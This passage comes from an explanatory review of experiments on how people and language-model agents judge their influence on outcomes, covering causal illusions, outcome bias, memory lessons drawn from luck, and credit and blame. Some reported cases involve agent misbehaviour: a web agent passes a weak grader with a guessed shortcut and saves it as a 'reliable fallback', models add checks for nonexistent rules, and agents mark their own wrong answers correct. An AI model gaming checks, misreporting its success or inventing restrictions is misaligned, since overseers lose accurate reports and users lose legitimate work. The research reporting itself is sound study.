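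*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that ΔP correctly measures a cause's strength if causes simply add to the outcome's probability. If each cause can produce the outcome independently of the others, the right measure is "causal power", which divides ΔP by the share of cases that would not have recovered anyway. For the restarts that raised recovery from 60% to 72%, causal power is 0.12/0.40, or 30%, meaning that a restart ends three in ten of the outages that would otherwise have lasted. When the recovery rates with and without a restart are equal, both measures give zero, so a positive answer is wrong under either one.

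### The agent that always acts

If the agent acts in every incident, c and d are both zero, so the second half of the formula is zero divided by zero, no matter how many incidents are recorded. A record of 75 recoveries in 100 incidents is consistent with the action having produced all 75, having had no effect, or having prevented another 25, so ΔP could lie anywhere from +0.75 to −0.25.

An agent that nearly always acts can estimate its effect only slightly better than one that always acts. If 75% of services recover whether or not the agent acts, the margin of error on ΔP after 100 incidents is about 17 percentage points when the agent acts in 50 of them, 21 points when it acts in 80, and 39 points when it acts in 95.

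If an action works, withholding it loses good outcomes. In the restart example, withholding it in 50 of 100 incidents loses six recoveries on average. An agent rewarded for recoveries therefore has a reason to act every time, and the better it gets at its job, the less it can learn about its influence from its own record. It could compare its results with other data, such as records from before its deployment, but anything else that changed in the meantime would distort the comparison. Leaving the service alone in randomly chosen incidents, as in the earlier test of restarts, provides the missing data on what happens without the action.

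### A thousand useless treatments

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, by María Victoria Carro and colleagues, gave the contingency judgement task to three models from 2024. An algorithm generated 1,000 medical scenarios with a ΔP of zero, ten for each of 100 pairs of treatment and illness. Some pairs had invented names, such as Glimber for Drizzlemorn disorder, and some had placeholders, such as Medicine Y for Disease X. Others came from alternative medicine or matched an established drug with what it usually treats, such as paracetamol with fever.

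Each scenario listed between 20 and 100 patients. In one that the paper prints in full, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not take it. The prompt cast the model as a doctor or medical researcher and asked how effective the treatment was, on a scale where 0 meant "non-effective", 50 "quite effective" and 100 "totally effective". The model had to reply with only a number.

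| Model | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

The correct rating was always zero. These figures come from ten answers per scenario. The means were similar with one answer per scenario, but an earlier version of the paper reported higher shares of zeros, at 12.1% for Claude and 28.5% for Gemini. This may be because the later version averaged the ten answers before counting zeros, so one positive answer was enough to raise the average above zero.

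Carro and colleagues conclude that the models have not reliably learned to base causal judgements on contingency. That seems right for these three models answering in this format. The researchers also see the results as evidence that language models repeat causal language without understanding it, but the experiment is too weak to support that claim.

The experiment's biggest gap is that every treatment was useless. A model that rates useless drugs 40 and excellent drugs 90 would get the same score as one that rates every drug 40, even though only the first can tell real effects from null ones and merely uses the scale oddly. Carro and colleagues list positive and negative contingencies as future work.

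The scale is also a problem because zero is its lowest point, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme values. The word "effective" is ambiguous too. A model that reported the recovery rate among treated patients would write 50 for the printed scenario, which is the median rating of both Claude and Gemini in the paper's summary table. Someone could check this explanation by testing whether ratings in the published data rise with that recovery rate.

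Zero is not always the most reasonable estimate. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* points out that prior beliefs affect estimates whenever samples are finite. With only six untreated patients, the margin of error in the printed scenario is about 44 points, so a doctor who expects most medicines in trials to have some effect could defend a rating somewhat above zero, but an average of 76 would be much harder to defend. The models rated invented and placeholder treatments at least as highly as real ones, so knowledge of particular treatments doesn't explain the ratings.

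The order of the list may also have affected the ratings. In the printed scenario, the first 13 patients all take the medicine and recover, and Carro and colleagues suggest that early coincidences like these could raise the ratings. The prompt also forbade explanations, so the models could not write down the four counts before answering.

The same models did better in ordinary writing, so the size of the causal illusion depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. For the earlier version of the paper, the models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. Writing as journalists, GPT-4o-Mini claimed or suggested causation in 35.4% of headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. A study of press releases written by people had found exaggeration in 22%.

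The main limitation for self-attribution is that the models judged a drug that other people had or had not taken. The models never acted themselves, so the experiment measured an illusion of causality in general, and we don't know whether they would have rated the effects of their own actions higher or lower.

### Models that choose their own tests

No one seems to have published a replication on models from 2026, with or without reasoning and code, or to have run a version in which the model decides when to act and then rates its own influence. A current model that can run code should easily count the trials in each of the four cells, so a replication that invited calculation would probably find many more ratings of zero. We would learn less from it about what an agent assumes at the end of a long run, when nobody has arranged its history into a list or asked it to count.

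In the closest recent experiment, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let six models investigate a machine. Two of four objects could switch it on, either separately or only together, depending on the trial. The model placed objects on the machine, saw whether it switched on, and repeated this until it was ready to name the working objects and the rule. Here are the trials in which both answers were right:

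| | Either object is enough | Both objects are needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |

Samiei and colleagues write that models still lag behind the top human explorers when both objects are needed, but the researchers define top explorers as people with perfect scores. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. In every trial, it also had to dismiss two useless objects, including any that had been on the machine when the machine switched on, so the model can reject false causes when it tests them deliberately.

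A maintenance agent has a harder job than the models did, because this machine never switched on by chance and there was always an object that worked. The models also only had to find out how the machine worked, whereas a maintenance agent has to keep a service running.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) used the same kind of machine and found that models with less confirmation bias, the habit of choosing tests that fit what one already believes, solved the task more often. An agent that restarts a service in every outage has an extreme version of this habit, because it never tests whether the service would recover without a restart.

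*Prompt Carefully! ChatGPT Displays Rule-Based Insensitivity to Contingencies* tested four newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model repeatedly chose which of two opponents to play at rock–paper–scissors. The model had a 70% chance of beating one opponent for the first 40 rounds, and then the opponents swapped odds. The task measures whether a model changes its choices when their effects change, but a model could switch promptly and still misstate how much its choices had mattered.

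### What frequent success does to people

Experiments with people suggest that a version for acting models should vary how often the outcome occurs and whether it is welcome. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson let students choose, trial by trial, whether to press a button, and then showed them whether a green light came on. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* reports that the students judged how strongly the button affected the light after 40 trials. When the button had no effect, students without depression still felt in control if the light came on often. They also underestimated their real influence when the outcome was unwelcome. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* reports that other researchers have since found the effect of frequent outcomes in many tasks.

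Frequent action has a similar effect. In experiments that Matute and colleagues review, the illusion was stronger when a useless cause was present in 75% of trials than when it was present in 25%, and stronger still when the outcome was frequent too. The number of coincidences shows why:

| Out of 100 incidents with ΔP = 0 | 75% recover | 25% recover |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts in 80 | 60 successes after acting | 20 |
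| Agent acts in 20 | 15 | 5 |

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simple and standard model of learning in psychology, has the same weakness. It raises the expectation of an outcome when the outcome occurs unexpectedly and lowers it when an expected outcome doesn't occur. Matute and colleagues simulated the rule on records in which the outcome was equally likely with or without the supposed cause. It overestimated the cause's effect at first, and the error took longest to fade when both the cause and the outcome were frequent.

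People's goals and the downsides of acting affect how often they act, and so how strong the illusion gets. People who are trying to obtain an outcome act at nearly every opportunity and tend to think they are causing it. If the experimenters instead ask them to find out how much control they have, and advise them to act about half the time, they usually recognise that they have none. In another experiment, participants could give patients a useless drug. When the drug always had side effects, they gave it less often and believed less strongly that it worked. Both conditions that strengthen the illusion apply to an agent that is told to "keep the service up" and can restart it without penalty.

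*Beyond mediation* (2025) reports an experiment with 150 students in which prior expectations shifted judgements of control both directly and by changing how the students behaved. To separate these two effects in a model, an experimenter would have to vary what the prompt says about an action's effectiveness while fixing how often the model acts.

Alloy and Abramson's best-known result was that depressed students judged their control accurately. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* proposes that this happens because depressed people act less and so see fewer coincidences between their actions and the outcome. The result may be unreliable, because *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) found no link between depressive symptoms and illusory control in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students.

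False beliefs about control also affect how people act. In the two experiments in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people who saw a light bulb come on more often felt more in control of it, and those who felt more in control persisted longer as the rewards dwindled. If agents behave similarly, a run of lucky recoveries could make them repeat a useless fix long after it has stopped appearing to work.

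### A cursor that seems to obey

*Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* describes an experiment in which 48 adults moved one hand in a circle while watching a dot move in a circle on a screen. Special glasses hid their hands. In half of the 300 trials, the dot followed the hand. In the other half, it replayed a movement from an earlier trial, which sometimes matched the hand by chance because it was also a circle.

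Participants said they controlled the dot in 88% of the trials in which they did and in 36% of those in which they did not. They could therefore tell the difference, but they claimed control in 62% of all trials, although they knew they had it in only half. Unlike the experiment with useless treatments, this design measures both rates, so it can separate a poor ability to detect control from a general readiness to claim it.

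Participants were more likely to claim control when the dot, by chance, matched their hand more closely. The researchers then compared two accounts of how participants decided. In the first, the answer depends only on the match between hand and dot. The second adds a flattering tendency to start out leaning towards "I did it". The first account explained 66.5% of the variation between participants in the strength of the illusion, and adding the tendency raised this only to 66.9%.

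Chance matches may not explain the whole illusion, though. In a separate simulation based only on how each participant responded to matches, the bias towards claiming control was about a third as large as the participants' actual bias (−0.22 compared with −0.71 on a standard index where zero means no bias). The researchers present the study as a proof of concept.

An agent that reads timestamps could make the same mistake. If services recover on their own at random moments over ten minutes, one in ten of those recoveries will come in the minute after a restart that did nothing, and the log will look the same as if the restart had worked. Telling the agent to be modest would also make it claim less credit for real effects. The agent would do better to check how often services recover that quickly without a restart.

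### Whether it matters who acted

Matute and colleagues also tested whether people overrate a cause because it is their own action. In a yoked design, some participants decided which patients got a useless drug, while each of the others watched the recorded decisions and results of one of these participants. Both groups developed a similar illusion that the drug worked, which depended more on how often patients got the drug than on who had decided.

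One language model learned differently from its own choices than from someone else's. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Claude 1.3, a model from 2023, chose repeatedly between slot machines, with the earlier results listed in its prompt. The researchers fitted a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. A learning rate is the fraction of each surprise that is added to the previous expectation. After the model's own choices, the rate was 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. When the prompt said that someone else had played, the model learned equally from both.

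If an option succeeds half the time and an agent learns from successes at a rate of 0.35 and from failures at 0.08, its estimate of the success rate settles at around 0.35/(0.35 + 0.08), or 81%. With equal rates, the estimate settles at around 50%. An agent that learned in this asymmetric way would overrate whatever it usually did, but not what it watched others do.

The asymmetry may still help the agent choose well. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks only to earn as much as possible in such tasks, and the networks developed the same asymmetry, perhaps because it keeps one unlucky loss from driving the agent away from the better machine. Researchers also inferred the learning rates from the model's choices, without asking what it believed about either machine, and a habit of repeating earlier choices might produce a similar pattern.

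*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) used a yoked design to train two copies of a language model that differed only in whether their rewards depended on their own answers. The copy with control later learned a new task faster. Control over rewards evidently has a lasting effect on a model's weights, but learning speed does not show whether the model knows how much control it had.

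One could combine this design with the contingency judgement task. One copy of a model would decide when to act, a second would read the same record, labelled as another agent's, and both would estimate the recovery rate with and without the action. The experimenter would set the true ΔP to positive, zero and negative values. A consistent gap between the two copies' estimates would measure how much more or less influence a model attributes to its own actions than to another agent's.

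## Experiments in which the outcome is assigned by chance

A working agent usually decides what to do differently after seeing the result of one run, rather than a list of 100 trials. If the run succeeded or failed by luck, the agent may learn the wrong thing from it. Experimenters can test for this by keeping the decision the same and assigning the outcome themselves.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

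*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested people for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

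Each student rated both versions, which were placed far apart in the list. Across the seven matched pairs of cases, a success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found the bias.

Taking results into account is often sensible. If we don't know what the physician knew, a death is some evidence that the operation was riskier than a careful doctor would accept. We can also learn the odds for next time from results. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. Each draw is informative if you don't know how many cards are red, but not if you know that it is an ordinary deck and you put each card back. They therefore told the students the probabilities. The two versions of a case then differed only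 in how the outcome happened to turn out, so any difference in the ratings was a response to luck.

Stating the probabilities also helps separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, which is the tendency to think that whatever happened was likely all along. Language models may have hindsight bias too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study in which models' judgements about patients shifted in this way after the models saw what happened later.

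### One run, one lesson, one choice

Many agents now learn without any change to the model's weights. After each run the model writes a short lesson, and later runs read it. *Lessons from Luck* tests whether such lessons pass chance on to the next decision. The experiment has four steps:

1. Nakayashiki generated 256 small worlds, each with a recurring task, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices, and two interchangeable tools that cost the same. A log lists how often each tool succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool's success rate is between 80% and 93%, and the worse tool's is between 50% and 70%.
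2. A script describes the previous run, in which an agent read the log and picked either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision). The run then either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. Each world has all four combinations.
3. A language model reads the script and writes a lesson, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a memory system from 2025. ReasoningBank has one instruction for successful runs and another for failed runs.
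4. A fresh session of the same model sees the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory. It then names the tool it would call first in the next run.

In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the better tool's rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, and one more success raises the worse tool's rate from 60.4% to 60.6%, so the latest result is almost no reason to switch. The log determines which choice is correct, however the next run turns out. Scoring the choices by their results would make the score depend partly on luck, a problem that *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) raises about tests of models' decisions in general.

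In some sessions, the note from memory was the matching lesson. In others, it was the lesson written after the opposite outcome, a true but irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 usable answers. Nakayashiki had fixed and published the analysis plan before the main run.

### Separating the lesson from the bad news

A model might avoid a tool simply because it has just failed, whatever the note says. To isolate the lesson's contribution, Nakayashiki used a difference-in-differences. Let Y(o, m) be the share of answers that name the worse tool when the previous run had outcome o (f for failure, s for success) and the note is m (L for the lesson written from that run, N for the irrelevant fact). After a good decision, the lesson's effect is

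D = [Y(f, L) − Y(s, L)] − [Y(f, N) − Y(s, N)]

The bracket with L is the difference in the model's choices between failure and success when it reads the matching lesson. The bracket with N is the same difference when the model reads an irrelevant fact, so it measures the effect of the bad news alone. After a bad decision, f and s swap places, so a positive D means that a lucky success led the model back to the worse tool.

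These are the average rates at which the 11 models chose the worse tool:

| Previous run | Matching lesson | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant fact | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Better tool, failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Worse tool, succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

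Unlucky failures of the better tool changed later choices, but lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. After a good decision, D is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6). After a bad decision, it is (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points (interval −0.1 to 0.5).

When the model read the same failure lesson but the previous run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time, so the effect required both the lesson and a reported failure. The advice in the lesson may have made the difference, or the model may have reacted to reading about the failure twice. Nakayashiki names as the next control a note that repeats the failure as a plain fact, without advice, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

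The practical harm in this setting is small. In the sample world the better tool fails about 16% of the time, so an agent that kept only its latest lesson would pick the worse tool in about 2% of its runs. Its success rate would fall by less than half a percentage point. The drop could be larger if misleading lessons accumulated, which the experiment did not test.

### Sound advice applied to the wrong moment

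The lessons show that an agent can make a wrong choice without a wrong belief about causes. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. This is reasonable advice for recovering from an error, but a fresh session that read it began the next run with the worse tool and cited the advice as its reason.

Grok 4.7 misjudged the evidence when it wrote in a lesson that a tool's historical success rate was "a weak tie-break, not a health check", although the log covered 180 runs of each tool and included a statement that failures were independent. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

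The experiment measured the next choice, and Nakayashiki never asked the models how much the choice of tool had contributed to the result. A model could have credited the worse tool for a lucky success and still followed the log. The study's 33,789 lessons are public, so someone could count how often the decision is credited or blamed in them. That count would be much closer to a measure of self-attribution, although the run in the script was not the model's own.

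### When a failure might be a warning

In half the worlds, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events, while in the other half it contained only the counts. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points with the note and 18.1 points without it, so most of the average effect comes from worlds in which a failure might have been a sign of a continuing fault.

This partly justifies switching, but the fault would have to be quite likely. In the sample world, switching improves the odds of success only if the better tool is more than 28% likely to be completely broken now, because a 28% chance would lower its expected success rate from 84.2% to about the worse tool's rate. Every prompt also described both tools as operational that day and the log as stable for months. Models that read an irrelevant fact stayed with the better tool 99.6% of the time after the same failure. The models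 seem not to have treated the failure as evidence of a lasting fault until a lesson suggested a change.

The models had no information about their notes except that they came from earlier runs of the task. They could reasonably have given a lesson some weight as a report of experience, since it might contain something missing from the log. This reason is much weaker where the log ruled out a lasting fault, and the 4.2 points that remain there look like a plain error.

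### Bad luck taught more than good luck

Here the models judged good decisions more harshly after bad luck, while good luck did little to improve their opinion of bad ones. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that agents will mistake lucky successes for skill. Two findings suggest that they might: people have a self-serving bias, and in the experiment with slot machines, Claude 1.3 learned more from good surprises than from bad ones.

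DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to the expected error. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the model chose it again in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki counts this as too little evidence of an effect under the plan's strict test.

The wording of the instructions may explain the asymmetry. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which implies that the agent did something wrong. When a good decision fails by chance, the model should answer that nothing needs to change, but the instructions don't include that option.

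Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, found that telling models that games are failing can make them invent failures. They showed five models records of a board game in which every move was legal, and let the models add checks to block illegal moves. Some of the games repeated a square, which the rules allowed. When the instruction said that the games were failing, the models added a check for a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs, usually citing the repeated square. They did so in none of the runs with a neutral instruction. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so this is more a weakness of particular models than a general one. Neutral wording didn't always prevent the error. When the models kept adding checks over four rounds, the false check appeared in 11 of 60 runs even without any mention of failures.

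The experiment also made it easy not to be misled by lucky successes. The log provided evidence against them, and the scripted agent gave no reason for picking the worse tool, so a lesson had no argument to repeat. The script did state a reason after a good decision, so the two kinds of run differed in more than the quality of the choice. Many working agents have no record of 240 earlier runs with each tool. If such an agent succeeds on its first try with a poor tool, it has little else to go on, and we can infer very little from the small effect in this study about what it would conclude.

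### Changing the instruction

Nakayashiki tried two changes. One kept ReasoningBank's instructions and added a note of three sentences, which told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other used a single instruction after both successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. These are the rates at which each model chose the worse tool after an unlucky failure of the better one:

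| Model | Original instructions | With the added note | Single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
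| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Few models were close to the average of 11.6%. Three were never misled, and Qwen 3.8 Max was misled in almost two worlds out of five. The effect passed the strict test in the six models at the top of the table. Each model read only its own lessons, so the figures don't show whether a model like Qwen writes worse lessons than the others or is more easily swayed by the lessons it reads.

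Qwen 3.8 Max still chose the worse tool a third of the time, which is striking because the added note nearly gives the right answer. The single instruction worked better on average, but it changed two things at once. Neither version helped Mistral Large 4 much.

These figures don't prove that the changes make agents learn better, because every failure in the experiment was a fluke and an agent that never learned from failure would get a perfect score. To show whether the single instruction improves judgement or just discourages change, the experiment would also need worlds in which a tool has really broken and the agent should switch.

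The models still followed bad lessons even though they resisted bad orders. In all 1,024 of its answers, Kimi K3 ignored the order to use the worse tool, but it chose that tool after one unlucky failure in eight when it followed its own lessons. A developer who tested only whether an agent obeys planted orders would have missed the problem.

### Lucky shortcuts in real tasks

Agents that do real tasks and keep their lessons for many runs have turned lucky successes into habits. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran ReasoningBank and an older memory system on web-browsing tasks. In one task, the agent had to find out whether a university in Pittsburgh was within an hour's drive of the airport. The map site's route planner did not load, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance and guessed a driving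 time. It answered yes and passed, because the grader only looked for the word "yes". The agent then saved the shortcut as a "reliable fallback" for later tasks. In other runs the shortcut entered memory at different times or not at all, and the agent used it more often when it appeared earlier.

Correct answers marked wrong also affected the lessons the agent saved. When asked how much a customer had spent on a certain day, the agent correctly answered $0.00, but the grader marked this wrong because the expected answer was "0". The agent then attributed the failure to a mistake it hadn't made and saved a lesson about checking for purchases under other accounts.

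Because early accidents feed into later tasks, memory can make an agent's results less predictable. Ye and colleagues found that with GPT-5-mini, repeated runs varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. The pattern was weak with two other models, appearing in 7 and 5 of 12 comparisons. The effect of memory also depended on task order. In the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easier tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which could have been noise. In shuffled orders it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. Clearer instructions and more detailed feedback recovered about a third of that loss. We can't say how much of the rest comes from agents misreading luck, because they also saved useless lessons, such as advice to use programming interfaces they couldn't access.

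In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) describe a more extreme failure in old records of GPT-3.5 agents that wrote reflections after each failed attempt at a simulated household task. One agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In two other tasks, which had previously taken the agent seven and eight attempts, wiping its memory let it succeed on the first. Dixit and colleagues blame the pass-or-fail feedback, which left the agent to guess what had gone wrong. The newer GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time, so newer agents probably no longer make such basic mistakes.

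### Successes that never happened

Ye and colleagues told their agents whether each task had passed, but many working agents have to grade themselves. An agent that wrongly believes it succeeded will credit its actions with a result that doesn't exist. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), models answered factual questions and then marked their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

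Such errors can lead to more errors. In a further test, an agent answered 1,534 questions by writing database queries, stored each query with its own verdict on whether it was correct, and looked up the four most similar cases before each new question. Its grader marked 90% of the correct queries as correct, but also 76% of the wrong ones. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the four cases was a wrong query marked as correct, and 61% wrong when all four were.

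Suppose the agent initially gets 32 of 100 questions wrong. Its grader approves about 24 of the wrong queries and 61 of the 68 correct ones, so 28% of its trusted memories are false. Those memories lead to further mistakes, which add more false memories. Asadolahi and colleagues calculate that the process settles when the agent gets 49 of 100 questions wrong. The grader then approves 37 wrong queries and 46 correct ones, so 45% of trusted memories are false. They observed a share of 42%.

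The memories may not have caused all the extra mistakes, which makes the close match less convincing. An agent that got four similar questions wrong would probably get the next one wrong even without the memories. The researchers checked that the pattern held among easy, moderate and hard questions, but questions can differ in many other ways.

A direct intervention gives better evidence. Asadolahi and colleagues wrote a simple program that marked down stored queries if they crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. Nine in ten of the queries it flagged were wrong. With nothing else changed, the program raised the agent's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two orderings of the questions. An agent without memory scored 52.4%, so even the uncorrected memory helped slightly on balance.

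Asking other models to check the grades helped much less. For the factual questions, three models from the GPT-5.4 family re-marked the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5, and even when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Their mistakes tended to match the ones in the original grades. The verdicts of a checker that looked up outside evidence had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.29 for the best of the three models.

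## Experiments in which models divide credit and blame

To judge its influence on a success or failure, an agent that worked alone mainly has to account for luck, while one that worked with a user or another agent also has to account for their contribution. Experiments so far have found some self-serving attribution, but also models that blame themselves for nearly everything.

### Two foragers and one location

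In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a game that 764 people had already played. The game has nine locations leading towards a predator. Location L is worth L² points, so the ninth is worth 81, but the risk of an attack also grows along the way. An attack takes away 10 points. Each agent first played 120 rounds alone to learn the risks, then 60 rounds with a partner. Each partner privately chose a location, and the game sent both to the midpoint, rounded up. If one chose 3 and the other 6, both foraged at 5 and got the same result.

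After each round, the agent saw both choices and the result. It then rated how much credit it deserved for a win, or how much blame for an attack, compared with its partner. The options were 0 (completely my partner), 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (completely me). The instructions stated that the partner would not see the rating.

On average, the agents claimed 0.031 more credit for wins than blame for attacks, while people claimed 0.081 more. An agent would produce a gap of 0.031 by answering one step higher after a win in one round out of eight. The gap is small partly because the agents used little of the scale. They answered 0.5 in 74% of rounds and never answered 1. Relative to the variation between participants, the bias was nearly as large in agents as in people (0.43 and 0.48 standard deviations).

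All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an old open model from Meta, and differed only in a short persona that made them more or less willing to take risks. The average is therefore precise for this model but is very weak evidence about any other.

### What a correct division would be

The midpoint rule gives both choices equal weight, so partners who choose the same location each deserve half the credit for a win and half the blame for an attack. On average, the agents claimed exactly half in both cases, while people in the same position claimed 0.524 of the credit and 0.501 of the blame.

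Different choices need a baseline. Suppose each partner would otherwise have stayed at location 1, and that one chose 3 and the other 7, so they foraged at 5. The Shapley formula, which divided credit between the steps of a run earlier, also works for two partners. As *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains, one averages what each achieves alone with what each adds to the other:

| | Points gained alone | Points added to the partner's choice | Average | Share |
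|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 25 − 16 = 9 | 6 | 25% |
| Chose 7 | 16 − 1 = 15 | 25 − 4 = 21 | 18 | 75% |

The shares are proportional to the 2 and 6 steps the partners moved away from location 1. This is always true with squared rewards, apart from rounding. If the risk of attack rises by the same amount at every location, the blame for an attack also splits 25 to 75.

If each partner would otherwise have chosen 5, the cautious one moved the pair back by one location and the bold one moved it forward by one, so the cautious one made an attack less likely and deserves no blame. Some theories of responsibility ignore the size of a contribution. *Responsibility and blame* defines responsibility in a way that gives each person one half in a case where one of two people dumped 900 pounds, although it acknowledges that, intuitively, the larger contributor deserves more blame. An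 agent that always answers 0.5 could use this definition to justify its answer.

The agents' average gap of 0.031 between credit and blame is an error whichever baseline one prefers, because shares have to add up to the whole. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) calls this condition efficiency. Both partners rate every round, so under any one standard their credit shares and their blame shares should each average 0.5, and the average gap should be zero.

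Adding up the partners' claims shows where the error lies:

| | Agents, credit | Agents, blame | People, credit | People, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer location | 0.434 | 0.430 | 0.469 | 0.300 |
| Chose the riskier location | 0.656 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 0.619 |
| Sum | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.92 |

The sums are approximate because participants spent different numbers of rounds in each position. The agents' shares of the blame added up to almost exactly 100%, and their shares of the credit added up to about 109%. People also claimed too much credit, but the blame they accepted added up to less than 100%.

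The agents also tied credit to boldness more closely than they tied blame to it. For each location they were ahead of their partner, their share of the credit rose by 0.049 after a win, but their share of the blame rose by only 0.036 after an attack. With location 1 as the baseline, the correct rise around their average choice is about 0.054. People showed the reverse pattern, with a rise of 0.042 after a win and 0.066 after an attack, when the correct rise was about 0.065. By this standard, the agents divided credit well and people divided blame well, which one would not guess from the averages alone.

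### The same failure seen from two roles

People tend to blame traffic when they are late and laziness when someone else is, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models for it using 200 invented records of failed tasks. GPT-5.1 wrote the records under instructions to leave the cause of each failure open. A timeout, for example, might come from a slow server or from the agent's own settings. The agent works for a human user in half the records and carries out another agent's plan in the other half.

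Each model read every record twice. One prompt cast it as the agent that had failed (the actor) and the other as an outside auditor (the observer), and both times it had to choose between a fault in the agent and an external cause. There were 100 records of each kind, so these are both counts and percentages:

| Model | Human-agent: actor blames circumstances, observer blames agent | Human-agent: the reverse | Human-agent: both blame agent | Agent-agent: actor blames circumstances, observer blames agent | Agent-agent: the reverse | Agent-agent: both blame agent |
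|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 23 | 5 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 31 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 25 | 4 | 28 |

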